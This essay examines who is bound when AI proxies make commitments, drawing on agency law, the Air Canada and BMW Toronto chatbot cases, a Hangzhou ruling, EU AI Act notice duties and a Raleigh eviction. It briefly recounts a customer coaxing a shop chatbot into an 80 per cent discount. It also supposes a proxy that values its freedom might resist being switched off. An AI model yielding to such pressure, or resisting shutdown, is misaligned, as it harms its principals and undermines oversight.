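# Who answers for commitments made by expendable AI proxies

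## How one party can bind another, and what is different about AI

An AI proxy is an AI system that negotiates, makes promises or speaks officially for someone else. Companies use them to answer customers and buy supplies, individuals use them to shop and settle disputes, and some governments have given them public roles. The person, company or state behind the proxy is the principal, and whoever deals with the proxy and may rely on its words is the counterparty. Long before computers existed, courts had to decide when one person's word commits another, and their answers make up the law of agency. That law developed around human go-betweens, who can lose money, a job or their reputation if they make promises they shouldn't. An AI proxy has none of these to lose, so its principal can let it promise freely and then disown it when a promise turns out badly.

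Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI proxy to buy 400 oak boards and to pay no more than €40 a board. The proxy writes to a timber supplier from the company's purchasing address, haggles, and accepts €55 a board. The supplier cuts the boards. The furniture maker then refuses to pay the €22,000, saying it never allowed anyone to spend more than €16,000.

### Where authority comes from

If a human buyer had sent those messages, the supplier's lawyer would first look at what the furniture maker had allowed the buyer to do. The usual reference in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of court-made law that judges often follow, though it doesn't bind them. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what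 the principal has told or shown him, that the principal wants it. This covers details that nobody spelled out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document sent by overnight mail but names no carrier, so the agent may pick one. The buyer here had a ceiling of €40 and so would have had no actual authority to agree to €55.

The supplier may still win, because a principal also answers for the authority that an agent appears to have. Apparent authority exists when a counterparty reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. If the furniture maker had made the buyer its head of purchasing and let him close orders for years, it would owe the full price, whatever it had told him in private.

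The leading English case is Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1964. A property developer named Kapoor was a director of a company that owned a single estate. The company's articles let the board appoint a managing director, but it never did. Kapoor acted as managing director anyway, with the other directors' knowledge, and hired a firm of architects to work on planning permission. When the firm claimed its fees, the company argued that Kapoor owed the money, but the court made the company pay. Kapoor had disappeared, and the architects never managed to serve him with the claim. Tax Management India, a legal information service, reprints long extracts from the decision.

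Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no actual authority to make:

- Someone represented to the counterparty that the agent could make contracts of that kind.
- That person had actual authority to manage the company's business, or at least the part of it that the contract concerned.
- The counterparty relied on the representation when it made the contract.
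- The company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to make it.

A principal often represents by conduct, without saying so, that an agent has authority. A board that lets a man act as managing director, for example, represents that he may. Apparent authority is a relation between the principal and the counterparty, and Diplock called the agent "a stranger" to it. None of his conditions for it concerns the agent's mind or assets, so the doctrine is easier than most to apply to software.

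An agent's claim to have authority is not enough on its own to bind the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the claim alone were enough, any employee or impostor could commit any company to any bargain, and the company could do nothing to prevent it. A principal is responsible for the titles it gives out and the dealings it tolerates because it controls them.

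The rule can hurt even a buyer who has checked who must approve a sale. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries and British territories, applied it in East Asia Company v PT Satria (2019). A director of a Bermudian company, working with a colleague on the board, signed an agreement to sell the company's only asset. The buyer had read the bye-laws and knew that only the board could approve such a sale, but it trusted the two directors' assurances that they had authority and never asked for a board resolution. The buyer lost. The judges accepted that the two men ran the business day to day, but held that this did not imply authority to make an exceptional sale from which both stood to gain. The lower court had remarked that proof of the board's approval would have been "neither difficult, expensive or time consuming" to produce.

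*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's chief drafter, describes an American case closer to the oak boards. A man emailed the railway company CSX from an address at the domain of a firm called Recovery Express and agreed to buy old rail cars for scrap. He took them away and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address, and lost, because a company email address shows that its holder has some connection with the company but not what the holder may sign. The judge observed that otherwise a night watchman with a company email account could commit the firm to the same contracts as its president.

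If ordinary agency rules applied to the AI proxy, the timber supplier could not win by pointing to the purchasing address or to the proxy's own statement that it was fully authorised. It would have a good case if the furniture maker had let the same proxy close earlier orders at similar prices and had paid for them. The secret price ceiling would then be no defence. In Kidd v Thomas A. Edison, a 1917 case that DeMott also discusses, a record company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's takings. The agent promised them unconditional fees, as was normal in the trade, and the court held the company to his promise. A price ceiling in a proxy's instructions is much the same kind of limit. The Privy Council also recognised that a principal can hold someone out as the person who passes on its decisions, which may matter for chatbots. Outsiders may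 then believe that person when he reports that the principal has approved a deal he could not have approved himself.

Even if the proxy had no authority at the time, the furniture maker can adopt the deal afterwards, which is called ratification. The principal can ratify by saying so or by conduct, such as accepting the boards and building tables from them, but it generally must know the material facts. It must also take the whole bargain, so it cannot keep the boards and insist on €40. The principal may still be tempted to wait, then ratify if the price of oak rises to €60 or plead that the proxy exceeded its authority if the price falls. The law limits this by letting the counterparty withdraw before ratification and by refusing late ratification where changed circumstances would make it unfair.

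### The agent who had no authority

A supplier who can show neither authority nor ratification still has a claim against a human buyer. A person who claims to contract for someone else impliedly promises that he has the power to do so, a promise lawyers call the warranty of authority. If he lacks that power, he owes the counterparty its losses, including the profit it expected from the deal. If the supplier can now sell the boards elsewhere for only €45, the buyer owes it €10 a board, or €4,000. He is not liable if he gave notice that he was not promising he had authority, or if the supplier knew he lacked it.

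The warranty takes over where apparent authority runs out. When the principal's conduct created the appearance, the principal must perform, and when the agent alone vouched for himself, the agent pays. Riedl and Desai point out what this does for trade: counterparties need not verify authority before every deal, and agents have a reason to stay within their limits. (That reassurance has its own limits, as the CSX case shows. A claim against a swindler with an empty bank account is worth little.)

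If the AI proxy takes the buyer's place again, the warranty is worthless, because the proxy is not a legal person. It cannot give a warranty or be sued, and it has no assets to seize. A human clerk might not have €4,000 either, but a court can question him under oath and may be able to take part of his wages. He knows this when he decides whether to agree to €55.

### Tool or agent

Most American authority holds that the rules for human agents do not apply to the AI proxy, contrary to the assumption above. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and the textbook writer Kleinberger (2011) states that a program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic contracts take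 the same position.

If the proxy is a tool, it cannot exceed its authority because it has none. Its messages to the timber supplier are the furniture maker's own, as if someone in the office had typed 55 instead of 40. DeMott concludes that a malfunction leaves the user in the same position as the failure of any other machine would, even if neither designer nor user foresaw it. She rejects the comparison with an employee on a "frolic" of his own, for whose wrongs the employer is not liable. The furniture maker therefore owes €22,000 unless general contract law releases it, for instance because the supplier knew that the acceptance was a mistake.

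Other scholars would treat the proxy as something like an agent with limited authority. Those Kolt cites include Samir Chopra and Laurence White, as well as Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. That description fits a negotiating AI system better than it fits a fax machine. Kolt also notes that the Restatement qualifies its comment with the words "at present". Under this approach the €40 ceiling matters again, and the supplier has to prove apparent authority. If it cannot, the furniture maker owes nothing and the supplier has only a warranty claim against the software.

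The approach that treats the technology as more independent is thus worse for the counterparty. Simon Chesterman, another scholar whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency rules stop being useful once AI systems act beyond their users' control, because the rules presume that the system itself carries some responsibility. Kolt mentions that the views might be reconciled on a spectrum, with the case for agency rules growing stronger as systems become more autonomous. Applying the rules that way would weaken the counterparty's position just as proxies became able to promise more, unless someone else was responsible for the warranty.

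The agency approach has some merit, because a furniture maker that set a clear limit and told its suppliers about it deserves better treatment than one that gave its proxy no limit. But contract law can reach that result without calling the proxy an agent, since a supplier who knew of the limit could not reasonably have taken €55 as the company's real answer. A system's unpredictability also does not show that the loss should fall on the person who had no part in choosing the system.

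### What makes a proxy expendable

A proxy is expendable when its principal can lose or disown it without consequence. Lack of assets is the most obvious part of this, and it makes the warranty of authority worthless. Lack of a lasting identity matters nearly as much in business. A human broker who goes back on his deals gets a bad reputation. The furniture maker can rename its proxy, change the underlying model or rewrite its instructions, and a supplier who has decided never to deal with that proxy again may not recognise it.

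A proxy also does not fear punishment. Kolt finds that the sanctions that keep human agents in line, which are dismissal, legal penalties and informal ones such as disgrace, are all hard to apply to AI. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, but AI systems do not value either by default. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Programming a proxy to value its own wealth would give it a motive to favour itself over its principal, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. Similarly, a proxy that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.

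Kolt cites Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, who observe that one trained system can be duplicated at will and can deal with billions of people. The principal loses almost nothing by withdrawing one copy. Copies can also make the same misjudgment about the price of oak in a thousand negotiations on the same afternoon, which turns a €6,000 overspend into €6 million and gives the principal a far stronger motive to deny responsibility.

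None of this would trouble the supplier if the furniture maker always stood behind its proxy, since the furniture maker has assets and a reputation to lose. But principals do not always stand behind even their human agents. DeMott suspects that in some cases about apparent authority, the agent really had authority, and the principal regretted the result and denied it, knowing that the counterparty could not prove otherwise. AI proxies make that denial easier, because a human agent can testify about what his employer told him, while a proxy's instructions and records are usually held by the principal or its software provider. Switching the proxy off does not necessarily release the principal, however. Under the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it continues for as long as the counterparty can reasonably believe that the proxy still has actual authority.

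### The missing third party

Much of the writing on AI and agency law is about a different worry, whether users can trust their own systems. Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI systems but expressly leaves aside whether it applies to them. He examines four problems from the user's side: what the system knows that its user does not, how much discretion it has, whose interests it serves, and when it may pass work on to other systems. He argues that the usual remedies will often fail because rewards do not motivate software, monitoring cannot keep up with its speed and scale, and penalties do not deter it. AI systems may also fail for a different reason, since they often go wrong through incompetence, whereas human agents typically do so through disloyalty. Kolt does turn to third parties when he argues that a system loyal only to its user may harm everyone else, for example through unfair price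 discrimination or purchases that damage the environment. Those are mostly injuries to outsiders, while the timber supplier has the narrower complaint that someone made it a promise and will not keep it.

Riedl and Desai argue that computer science models an agent as a relation between two parties, the system and whoever sets its goal, while agency law has always dealt with three. The third is the counterparty, who needs to know who the principal is to judge whether it can pay. If a human agent has authority and names his principal, the contract binds the principal and the counterparty but not the agent. If he conceals that he is acting for anyone, the counterparty can hold him to the contract himself. If an AI proxy conceals its principal, the counterparty has nobody to hold to the contract. Riedl and Desai warn that a malicious principal could use such a system to enter risky deals and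 then back out of those that go badly. In their example, a bot books restaurant tables for resale, and when nobody turns up the restaurant has no one to pursue, except perhaps the bot's developer if it can find out who that is. They add that if principals in general could keep the gains and refuse the losses, people would stop dealing with agents and trade through them would almost vanish.

Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI systems to disclose whom they act for, as part of training them to be honest. They also expect existing payment systems to provide much of the protection. A seller's software already requires a card or an account before it accepts an order, and a bank can often reverse a purchase that the user did not want. But reversing a payment moves the loss to the counterparty. If a furniture maker's proxy orders boards by mistake, the reversal protects the furniture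 maker and leaves the supplier with boards it has already cut. Riedl and Desai also point out that a proxy may negotiate and make promises before it reaches any system that checks identity or ability to pay. Much of what AI proxies say on behalf of companies and governments comes before any such check, and some of it never leads to a payment.

In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it as a list of harms to avoid and let engineers work out how to avoid them. They mention a businessman whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices and who honoured those prices. That is good practice, and the customers lost nothing by relying on him. But they were protected only because he was willing to pay, and agency law exists largely to deal with principals who are less willing.

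A promise by an AI proxy therefore raises three questions. Does the promise bind the principal, whether as its own act, through actual or apparent authority, or by ratification? Who pays if nobody keeps it, and can the counterparty identify, sue and collect from that person? What could the counterparty have checked beforehand? The buyer in PT Satria could have asked for a board resolution, and a government negotiating a treaty can ask to see the other side's full powers, the document that names who may commit a state. The timber supplier could have phoned the furniture maker before cutting the boards.

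## Air Canada and BMW Toronto: promises made to customers

Moffatt v Air Canada is the best-known ruling on what a company's chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada representative, who said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming the reduction after travelling.

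Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page. According to that page, customers could not claim the reduction once they had travelled. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

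In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports often present it as the airline's own words. Air Canada's argument was broader, since it would also have excused the airline from liability for information from its human staff.

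Rivers answered that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat. This is close to DeMott's view of software as a tool. Under this reasoning, there was no one else to hold responsible, and Rivers did not have to ask what authority the chatbot had.

### Careless information, not a broken contract

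The airline lost because of negligent misrepresentation, a term that Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used and Rivers supplied. To prove it, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. It could not explain why customers should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid the full fare to fly at such short notice.

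He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic cost Moffatt $20. The tickets, at $794.98 and $845.38, came to $1,640.36 and not $1,630.36, and the outbound bereavement fare of $380, with $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax, came to $464.23 and not $474.23. The difference should have been $670.88.)

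Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the terms of one. This matters because a company that breaks a contract owes damages however careful it was, while a company accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, perhaps by proving that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly. Air Canada offered no such evidence and did not even tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling gives little idea of how much care would have been enough.

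The decision also has limited legal weight despite its fame. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body for claims of up to $5,000. Its rulings do not bind courts in British Columbia or elsewhere. An employee represented Air Canada, which relied on its contract terms without filing a copy. A court that heard full argument on those terms could reach a different result.

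Unlike the tribunal in the Air Canada case, a Chinese court declined to hold a company to its chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The news site Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected the claim because an AI system has no legal status and so cannot make binding declarations of its own, and because the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG says the January 2026 judgment is final because neither side appealed.

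Both decisions start from the fact that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were therefore the company's, whereas the Hangzhou court concluded that no one had made the promise. The facts explain some of this difference. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada's own fares, which was its job, while Liang's was a general information service that offered its developer's money in the middle of an argument. Few users could reasonably think the developer had approved the offer. But the Hangzhou court's first reason, taken alone, would let any company disown anything its AI proxy promised.

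### The BMW buyback

Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. By 2026 it needed expensive repairs. While it was in the dealership's workshop, he asked online whether BMW Toronto would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on a CBC News report, describes the text message he soon received from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". Quinn offered him $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes the terms from the messages as "no money owing, and no cash back".

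Giacomelli was pleased but asked for more to see what would happen. He asked for $28,500 according to Jalopnik, or $28,000 according to The Autopian. Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then wrote, "Let's lock in today at 3:30." Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. He explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and said the dealership would pay about $20,000.

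The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, later told CBC that after a miscommunication by a human employee, the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the dealership restored the first offer once CBC had contacted it, and that Giacomelli accepted at once. No court forced the dealership to do this, despite The Drive's headline. Unlike Quinn, the dealership had a reputation to lose, but a customer whose story interested no journalist would have had to rely on the law.

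### Offer, counteroffer and acceptance

The Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario thinks the law would not have helped him. In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, it argues that no enforceable contract existed. Some of its reasons concern software, and others would apply equally to a human salesperson.

A contract begins with an offer, which states terms that the speaker will be bound by as soon as the other side agrees. Courts look at how a reasonable person would understand the words, whatever the speaker privately meant. Quinn's statement looks like an offer because it named a particular car and a price down to the cent, and the dealership could hardly say it still needed to see a car that was in its own workshop. TC Walker Lawyers' *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, published by the firm of a lawyer whom CBC interviewed, describes what looks like an even firmer offer, a written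 quote that named the customer and the car and was valid until 29 May 2026. In this account a human sales consultant sent the quote, which would make it harder still to blame the software.

Ontario law has provided for contracts made by programs since 2000, although the association doubts that a chatbot can make a contract and writes of contracts made by AI that "there is no provision for it in existing law". Under section 20 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* (2000), a contract may result from the interaction of a person and an "electronic agent", which the Act defines as a program that acts or responds without anyone reviewing what it does at the time. According to the explanatory note to Ontario's *Bill 88, Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* (2000), a contract can be valid even if the communication is automated at both ends. American states have similar rules. Under the Massachusetts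 General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can make a contract even if no individual knew of the terms.

The association also points out that Quinn was not registered with OMVIC, the body that licenses Ontario's car salespeople, and that there was no signed written contract. The registration argument is weak because licensing protects customers from unqualified sellers, and a court would be reluctant to let a dealer escape a bargain because it had used an unlicensed seller. The lack of a signed contract is a stronger argument. The Electronic Commerce Act treats an electronic message as writing if the recipient can refer back to it, which covers a text message, and it accepts electronic signatures. But a signature must be something that a person created or adopted in order to sign, and the name "Quinn" on a text message probably doesn't qualify. If Ontario's rules for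 car dealers require a signed contract, Giacomelli may have had only an appointment to sign one.

His larger problem was that he had asked for more money. In common law a counteroffer rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one. In the standard English case, Hyde v Wrench (1840), a man offered £950 for a farm priced at £1,000, was refused, and then tried to accept at £1,000. The court held that he was too late. Giacomelli believed, as most people who haggle probably do, that he could still accept the first figure, but the law allows that only if the other side repeats its offer. He would have been safer asking whether $27,162.79 was the dealership's best price, because a mere question leaves an offer open. The quote's expiry date would not have helped him either. A dealer can normally withdraw an offer early, even after promising to keep it open, unless the customer has paid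 for that promise.

After the counteroffer, the dealership could accept or refuse. Quinn replied "Sounds reasonable", but an acceptance has to be unqualified, and Quinn had added that the team would consider the figure. The message about 3:30 is stronger evidence of acceptance, and the lawyer whose opinion The Drive reports thought it gave Giacomelli reason to believe he had a deal. The message can be read in his favour in two ways. It may have been an acceptance of his higher figure, in which case the dealership owed him $28,000 or $28,500 and the phone call came too late. Or it may have been a renewal of the original offer, so that he could still accept $27,162.79, but he had not done so when the sales consultant rang, and the call ended that offer too. Only the first reading gives him a contract, and to adopt it a court would have to ignore what Quinn had just written about the team.

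The association is therefore probably right that there was no contract, but the same reasons would have applied if Quinn had been human. If Giacomelli had replied "I accept" to the first message, the dealership would have had to argue that Quinn lacked authority or that the dealership itself had made a mistake.

### Authority and obvious error

Quinn had no actual authority to set a price. Shadbolt told CBC that Quinn was only supposed to relay buyback offers that humans had made. But apparent authority depends on what the dealership led customers to believe, and the dealership had given Quinn a human name and the job of answering people who wanted to sell their cars. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) suggests that anything a company does to present a chatbot as an official channel makes the chatbot more likely to be able to bind the company, even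 if software cannot technically be an agent. CSX had relied only on a company email address, so its position was much weaker than Giacomelli's.

Shadbolt's explanation may even help the customer. The Privy Council accepted in PT Satria that a company can hold someone out as the person who reports its decisions. If Quinn's job was to pass on prices that humans had approved, a customer who got a price from Quinn could reasonably assume that a human had approved it. This reasoning does not apply to the higher figure, because Quinn had made clear that the team had not yet approved it. If a court regarded Quinn as a mere tool, it would skip these questions and treat the $27,162.79 as the dealership's own offer.

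The dealership would then have to argue that the mistake was obvious, because a person who knows, or plainly ought to know, that a price is a mistake cannot hold the other side to it. Courts have found this rule harder to apply when both sides were algorithms. The price was about 36 per cent above the dealership's later figure, for a car with serious faults, and it matched the loan balance to the cent. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, says that anyone with basic experience of used cars might have caught the error.

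But Giacomelli was a funeral director, and the match with his loan had an innocent explanation. A dealer who wants to make a sale easy might well offer to clear the customer's debt, and "no money owing, and no cash back" fits that kind of deal. The $20,000 figure was the opening bid of a buyer that had just discovered it had offered too much, not an independent valuation. A customer can't necessarily be expected to spot an error that a dealer should have caught. The Electronic Commerce Act does not help the dealership either, because its rule on errors protects only individuals who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program.

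The case would be different if the customer had worked to produce the error. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post from early 2026 about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it produced a code for 80 per cent off. The code did not work, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. A customer who had spent an hour pressing a chatbot for a bigger discount could hardly believe that the shop had meant to offer that price.

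### What each claim would pay

Several news reports treated the Air Canada ruling as proof that Giacomelli would have won. Jalopnik wrote that "Canadian law agrees" with him, and The Autopian wrote that the law seemed to be on his side. The reports overlooked how differently courts measure a loss in contract and misrepresentation claims.

Contract damages put the customer where he would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the car was worth $20,000, Giacomelli would have lost $7,162.79 on the first offer, and $8,000 or $8,500 if Quinn had accepted his higher one. Damages for misrepresentation put him where he would have been if nobody had made the false statement. Without Quinn's message, he would have had a faulty car worth $20,000 and a loan of $27,162.79. He still had both after the sales consultant's call, so his loss on this measure was close to nothing.

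Suppose instead that he had put down a $1,000 non-refundable deposit on another car that afternoon, and would not have done so without Quinn's offer. He could then claim the $1,000. If he had turned down $22,000 from another dealer and could no longer get it, he could claim $2,000. The sales consultant phoned within minutes, so the customer had no time to do either.

The two measures happened to produce the same amount for Moffatt, so the case looks as if it enforced a promise. Air Canada did offer the reduced fare to passengers who asked for it before they flew. If the chatbot had described the policy correctly, Moffatt could probably have asked in time and paid about $650 less, the same saving the chatbot had promised. BMW Toronto had no policy of paying $27,162.79 for such cars, so a correct answer from Quinn would have been worth nothing to Giacomelli.

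His case would also have had to fit the rules on misrepresentation, which normally cover statements of fact, not promises. The chatbot in Moffatt had described an existing policy, whereas Quinn's message was an offer. He could still have argued that the offer implied the fact that someone at the dealership had approved the price.

The gap between the two measures benefits a company that uses an expendable proxy. If misrepresentation is the customer's only claim, the company can let its chatbot quote generously, have a human check the figure afterwards and withdraw any offer it dislikes before the customer has spent money relying on it. The company may still get to make a lower bid to the disappointed customer, who has already decided to sell.

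### Disclaimers and AI notices

BMW Toronto has since said that only human employees will present buyback offers and that it will make clear to customers when they are dealing with AI. The first change matters far more in deciding who is bound. Customers who know they are dealing with software cannot infer from that alone that the company will refuse to honor what it says. Both sides in Moffatt accepted that the passenger had not been chatting with an employee, and the passenger still won. If Quinn had introduced itself as an AI system, Giacomelli might have asked for a person to confirm the price, but the legal analysis of offer and counteroffer would have been the same.

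A notice that limits the proxy's authority can change the outcome. If Quinn's message had included "estimate only, not an offer until a manager confirms it", no reasonable customer could have taken the price as final, so there would have been no offer to accept and no apparent authority to rely on. Holding a customer to such a limit is fair because he sees it before he acts and knows how to get a firm answer.

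General warnings that a chatbot may make mistakes are a more doubtful defence. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let businesses rely on boilerplate disclaimers when they present a chatbot as their official customer service, because the business chooses and supervises the system and the customer cannot tell which of its statements are authorised. She rejects the objection that liability will discourage innovation, saying that companies should not save money on staff by shifting the cost of errors to their customers. Her argument is persuasive against a small-print warning that contradicts the purpose of the service, but less so against a clear limit next to the price, since agency law has always let principals tell outsiders what their representatives may not do.

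The Moffatt decision does not settle how far a disclaimer can protect a company. Air Canada said that its terms protected it, but it never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they did. His reasoning suggests that a link to the correct policy is not enough, because the chatbot's reply included one and he still found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe the reply.

The European Union now requires companies to give the simpler kind of notice. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. The duty does not cover systems that only collect data or give automated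 responses, without a genuine two-way exchange. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the only grace period under Article 50 was for the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, and it ended on 2 December.

Providers need not give notice where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the speaker is an AI system. The Commission wants authorities to apply this exception narrowly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's guidelines treat the matter as obvious for trained staff who use an internal assistant, but not for certain chatbots on online platforms. A bot with a human first name that texts like a salesperson would be very unlikely to qualify. According to Stephenson Harwood's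 *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, makes the guidelines applicable only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all the Union's languages, but the duty in the Act itself did not depend on that adoption.

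The duty falls on the provider, meaning the business that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A dealership that commissioned its own Quinn could be a provider, but one that used another company's product would usually be a deployer, and Article 50(1) does not apply to deployers. The Act applies to businesses outside the Union if people use their system's output there, which would not cover a car sale in Toronto. The notice does not have to include whom the system represents, what it may agree to or whether a human has approved its price. A customer in Munich who receives an offer like Giacomelli's must now be told that Quinn is software, but he still has to phone the dealership to find out whether it will pay.

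## The Raleigh eviction: an AI assistant settles a dispute over rent

In November 2026 a landlord in Raleigh, North Carolina, evicted Laura Mack eleven days before the date its AI proxy had agreed she could pay her overdue rent. Unlike Moffatt, who was buying a ticket, and Giacomelli, who was selling a car, Mack already owed the money and wanted only more time to pay. Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* that landlords increasingly use chatbots to deal with renters, so other tenants may soon be in Mack's position.

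### What the emails show

Mack lived at Colony Townhome Apartments. On Sunday, 8 November, she got an email in the complex's name asking on what date she would pay $3,934.17 in overdue rent. She answered that she would pay at the end of the month, and the reply was, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." An eviction notice followed on 16 November, and she had to leave on 19 November.

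The local broadcaster WRAL saw the emails, and the other news accounts draw on its reporting. Landymore (2026) reports in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* that the messages ended with "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments" and did not mention AI. One expressed sympathy about a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, which helped convince her that someone in the office had written it.

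The rest comes from the two sides' accounts. Mack says a leasing employee told her that the emails came from Olivia, the complex's AI assistant, and that Olivia had granted the extension by mistake. Colony had told residents in December 2025 that Olivia could handle their questions about rent and maintenance, and Olivia's messages are supposed to carry an AI label. *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934*, a newsletter post by DRMahfouz (2026) that gives the fullest chronology, notes that the company has not publicly confirmed the employee's explanation or said whether Olivia was allowed to approve extensions.

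The leasing employee had blamed the software for the promise, but Colony's spokesperson, Alfred Leach, gave a different argument on 24 November. *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026) reports that he said Mack already had notice of the eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout". Leach's argument does not depend on whether the software or the manager wrote the email.

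The email is also less clear than the headlines suggest. "Works" might mean only that the office would take Mack's money on 30 November, since a landlord can evict a tenant and still collect the rent she owes. But the office asked her to pick a date and did not mention a lockout, which gave her good reason to think she could stay until then. Mack understood she had until 30 November to pay or find another place to live, according to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension*.

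### Whether a court had already ruled

In North Carolina a landlord cannot lawfully evict a residential tenant without going to court. The landlord files a claim for summary ejectment, a magistrate hears the case, and the loser has ten days to appeal. *Court OKs eviction after squatters refuse to leave North Carolina Airbnb* (Wilson, 2024) reports that squatters whom a Durham magistrate ordered out of an Airbnb in 2024 still had over a week to appeal. After the ten days, the landlord can ask the court clerk for a writ of possession, which instructs the sheriff to remove the tenant. The sheriff must tell the tenant roughly when he is coming.

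An eviction that began on 16 November could not lawfully have ended in a lockout three days later. If the notice Mack received on the 16th was the sheriff's, the magistrate had probably ruled by 6 November, two days before the email. Even if the clerk issued the writ on the morning of the lockout, the ruling would have come by 9 November. DRMahfouz said it was unclear whether proceedings had begun when Mack got her extension, but the timetable and Leach's reference to a court order make it likely that Colony already had its judgment.

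That weakens her position considerably. A North Carolina tenant can stop an eviction for unpaid rent by paying what she owes plus court costs, but only before judgment. After that, the landlord may go ahead with the eviction even if she offers the full amount.

Still, a judgment for possession allows a landlord to evict but does not require it to. The eviction could not proceed until Colony requested the writ, and Colony could have asked the sheriff to hold off. It could have kept Olivia's promise by waiting, even though Leach is right that a payment plan does not cancel a court order.

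Mack went to the Wake County courthouse on 19 November but could not prevent the lockout. By 21 November she was staying in a hotel. Landymore reports that she has asked a court to reverse the eviction, and *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her on 2 December as still fighting it. There is no sign yet of a ruling.

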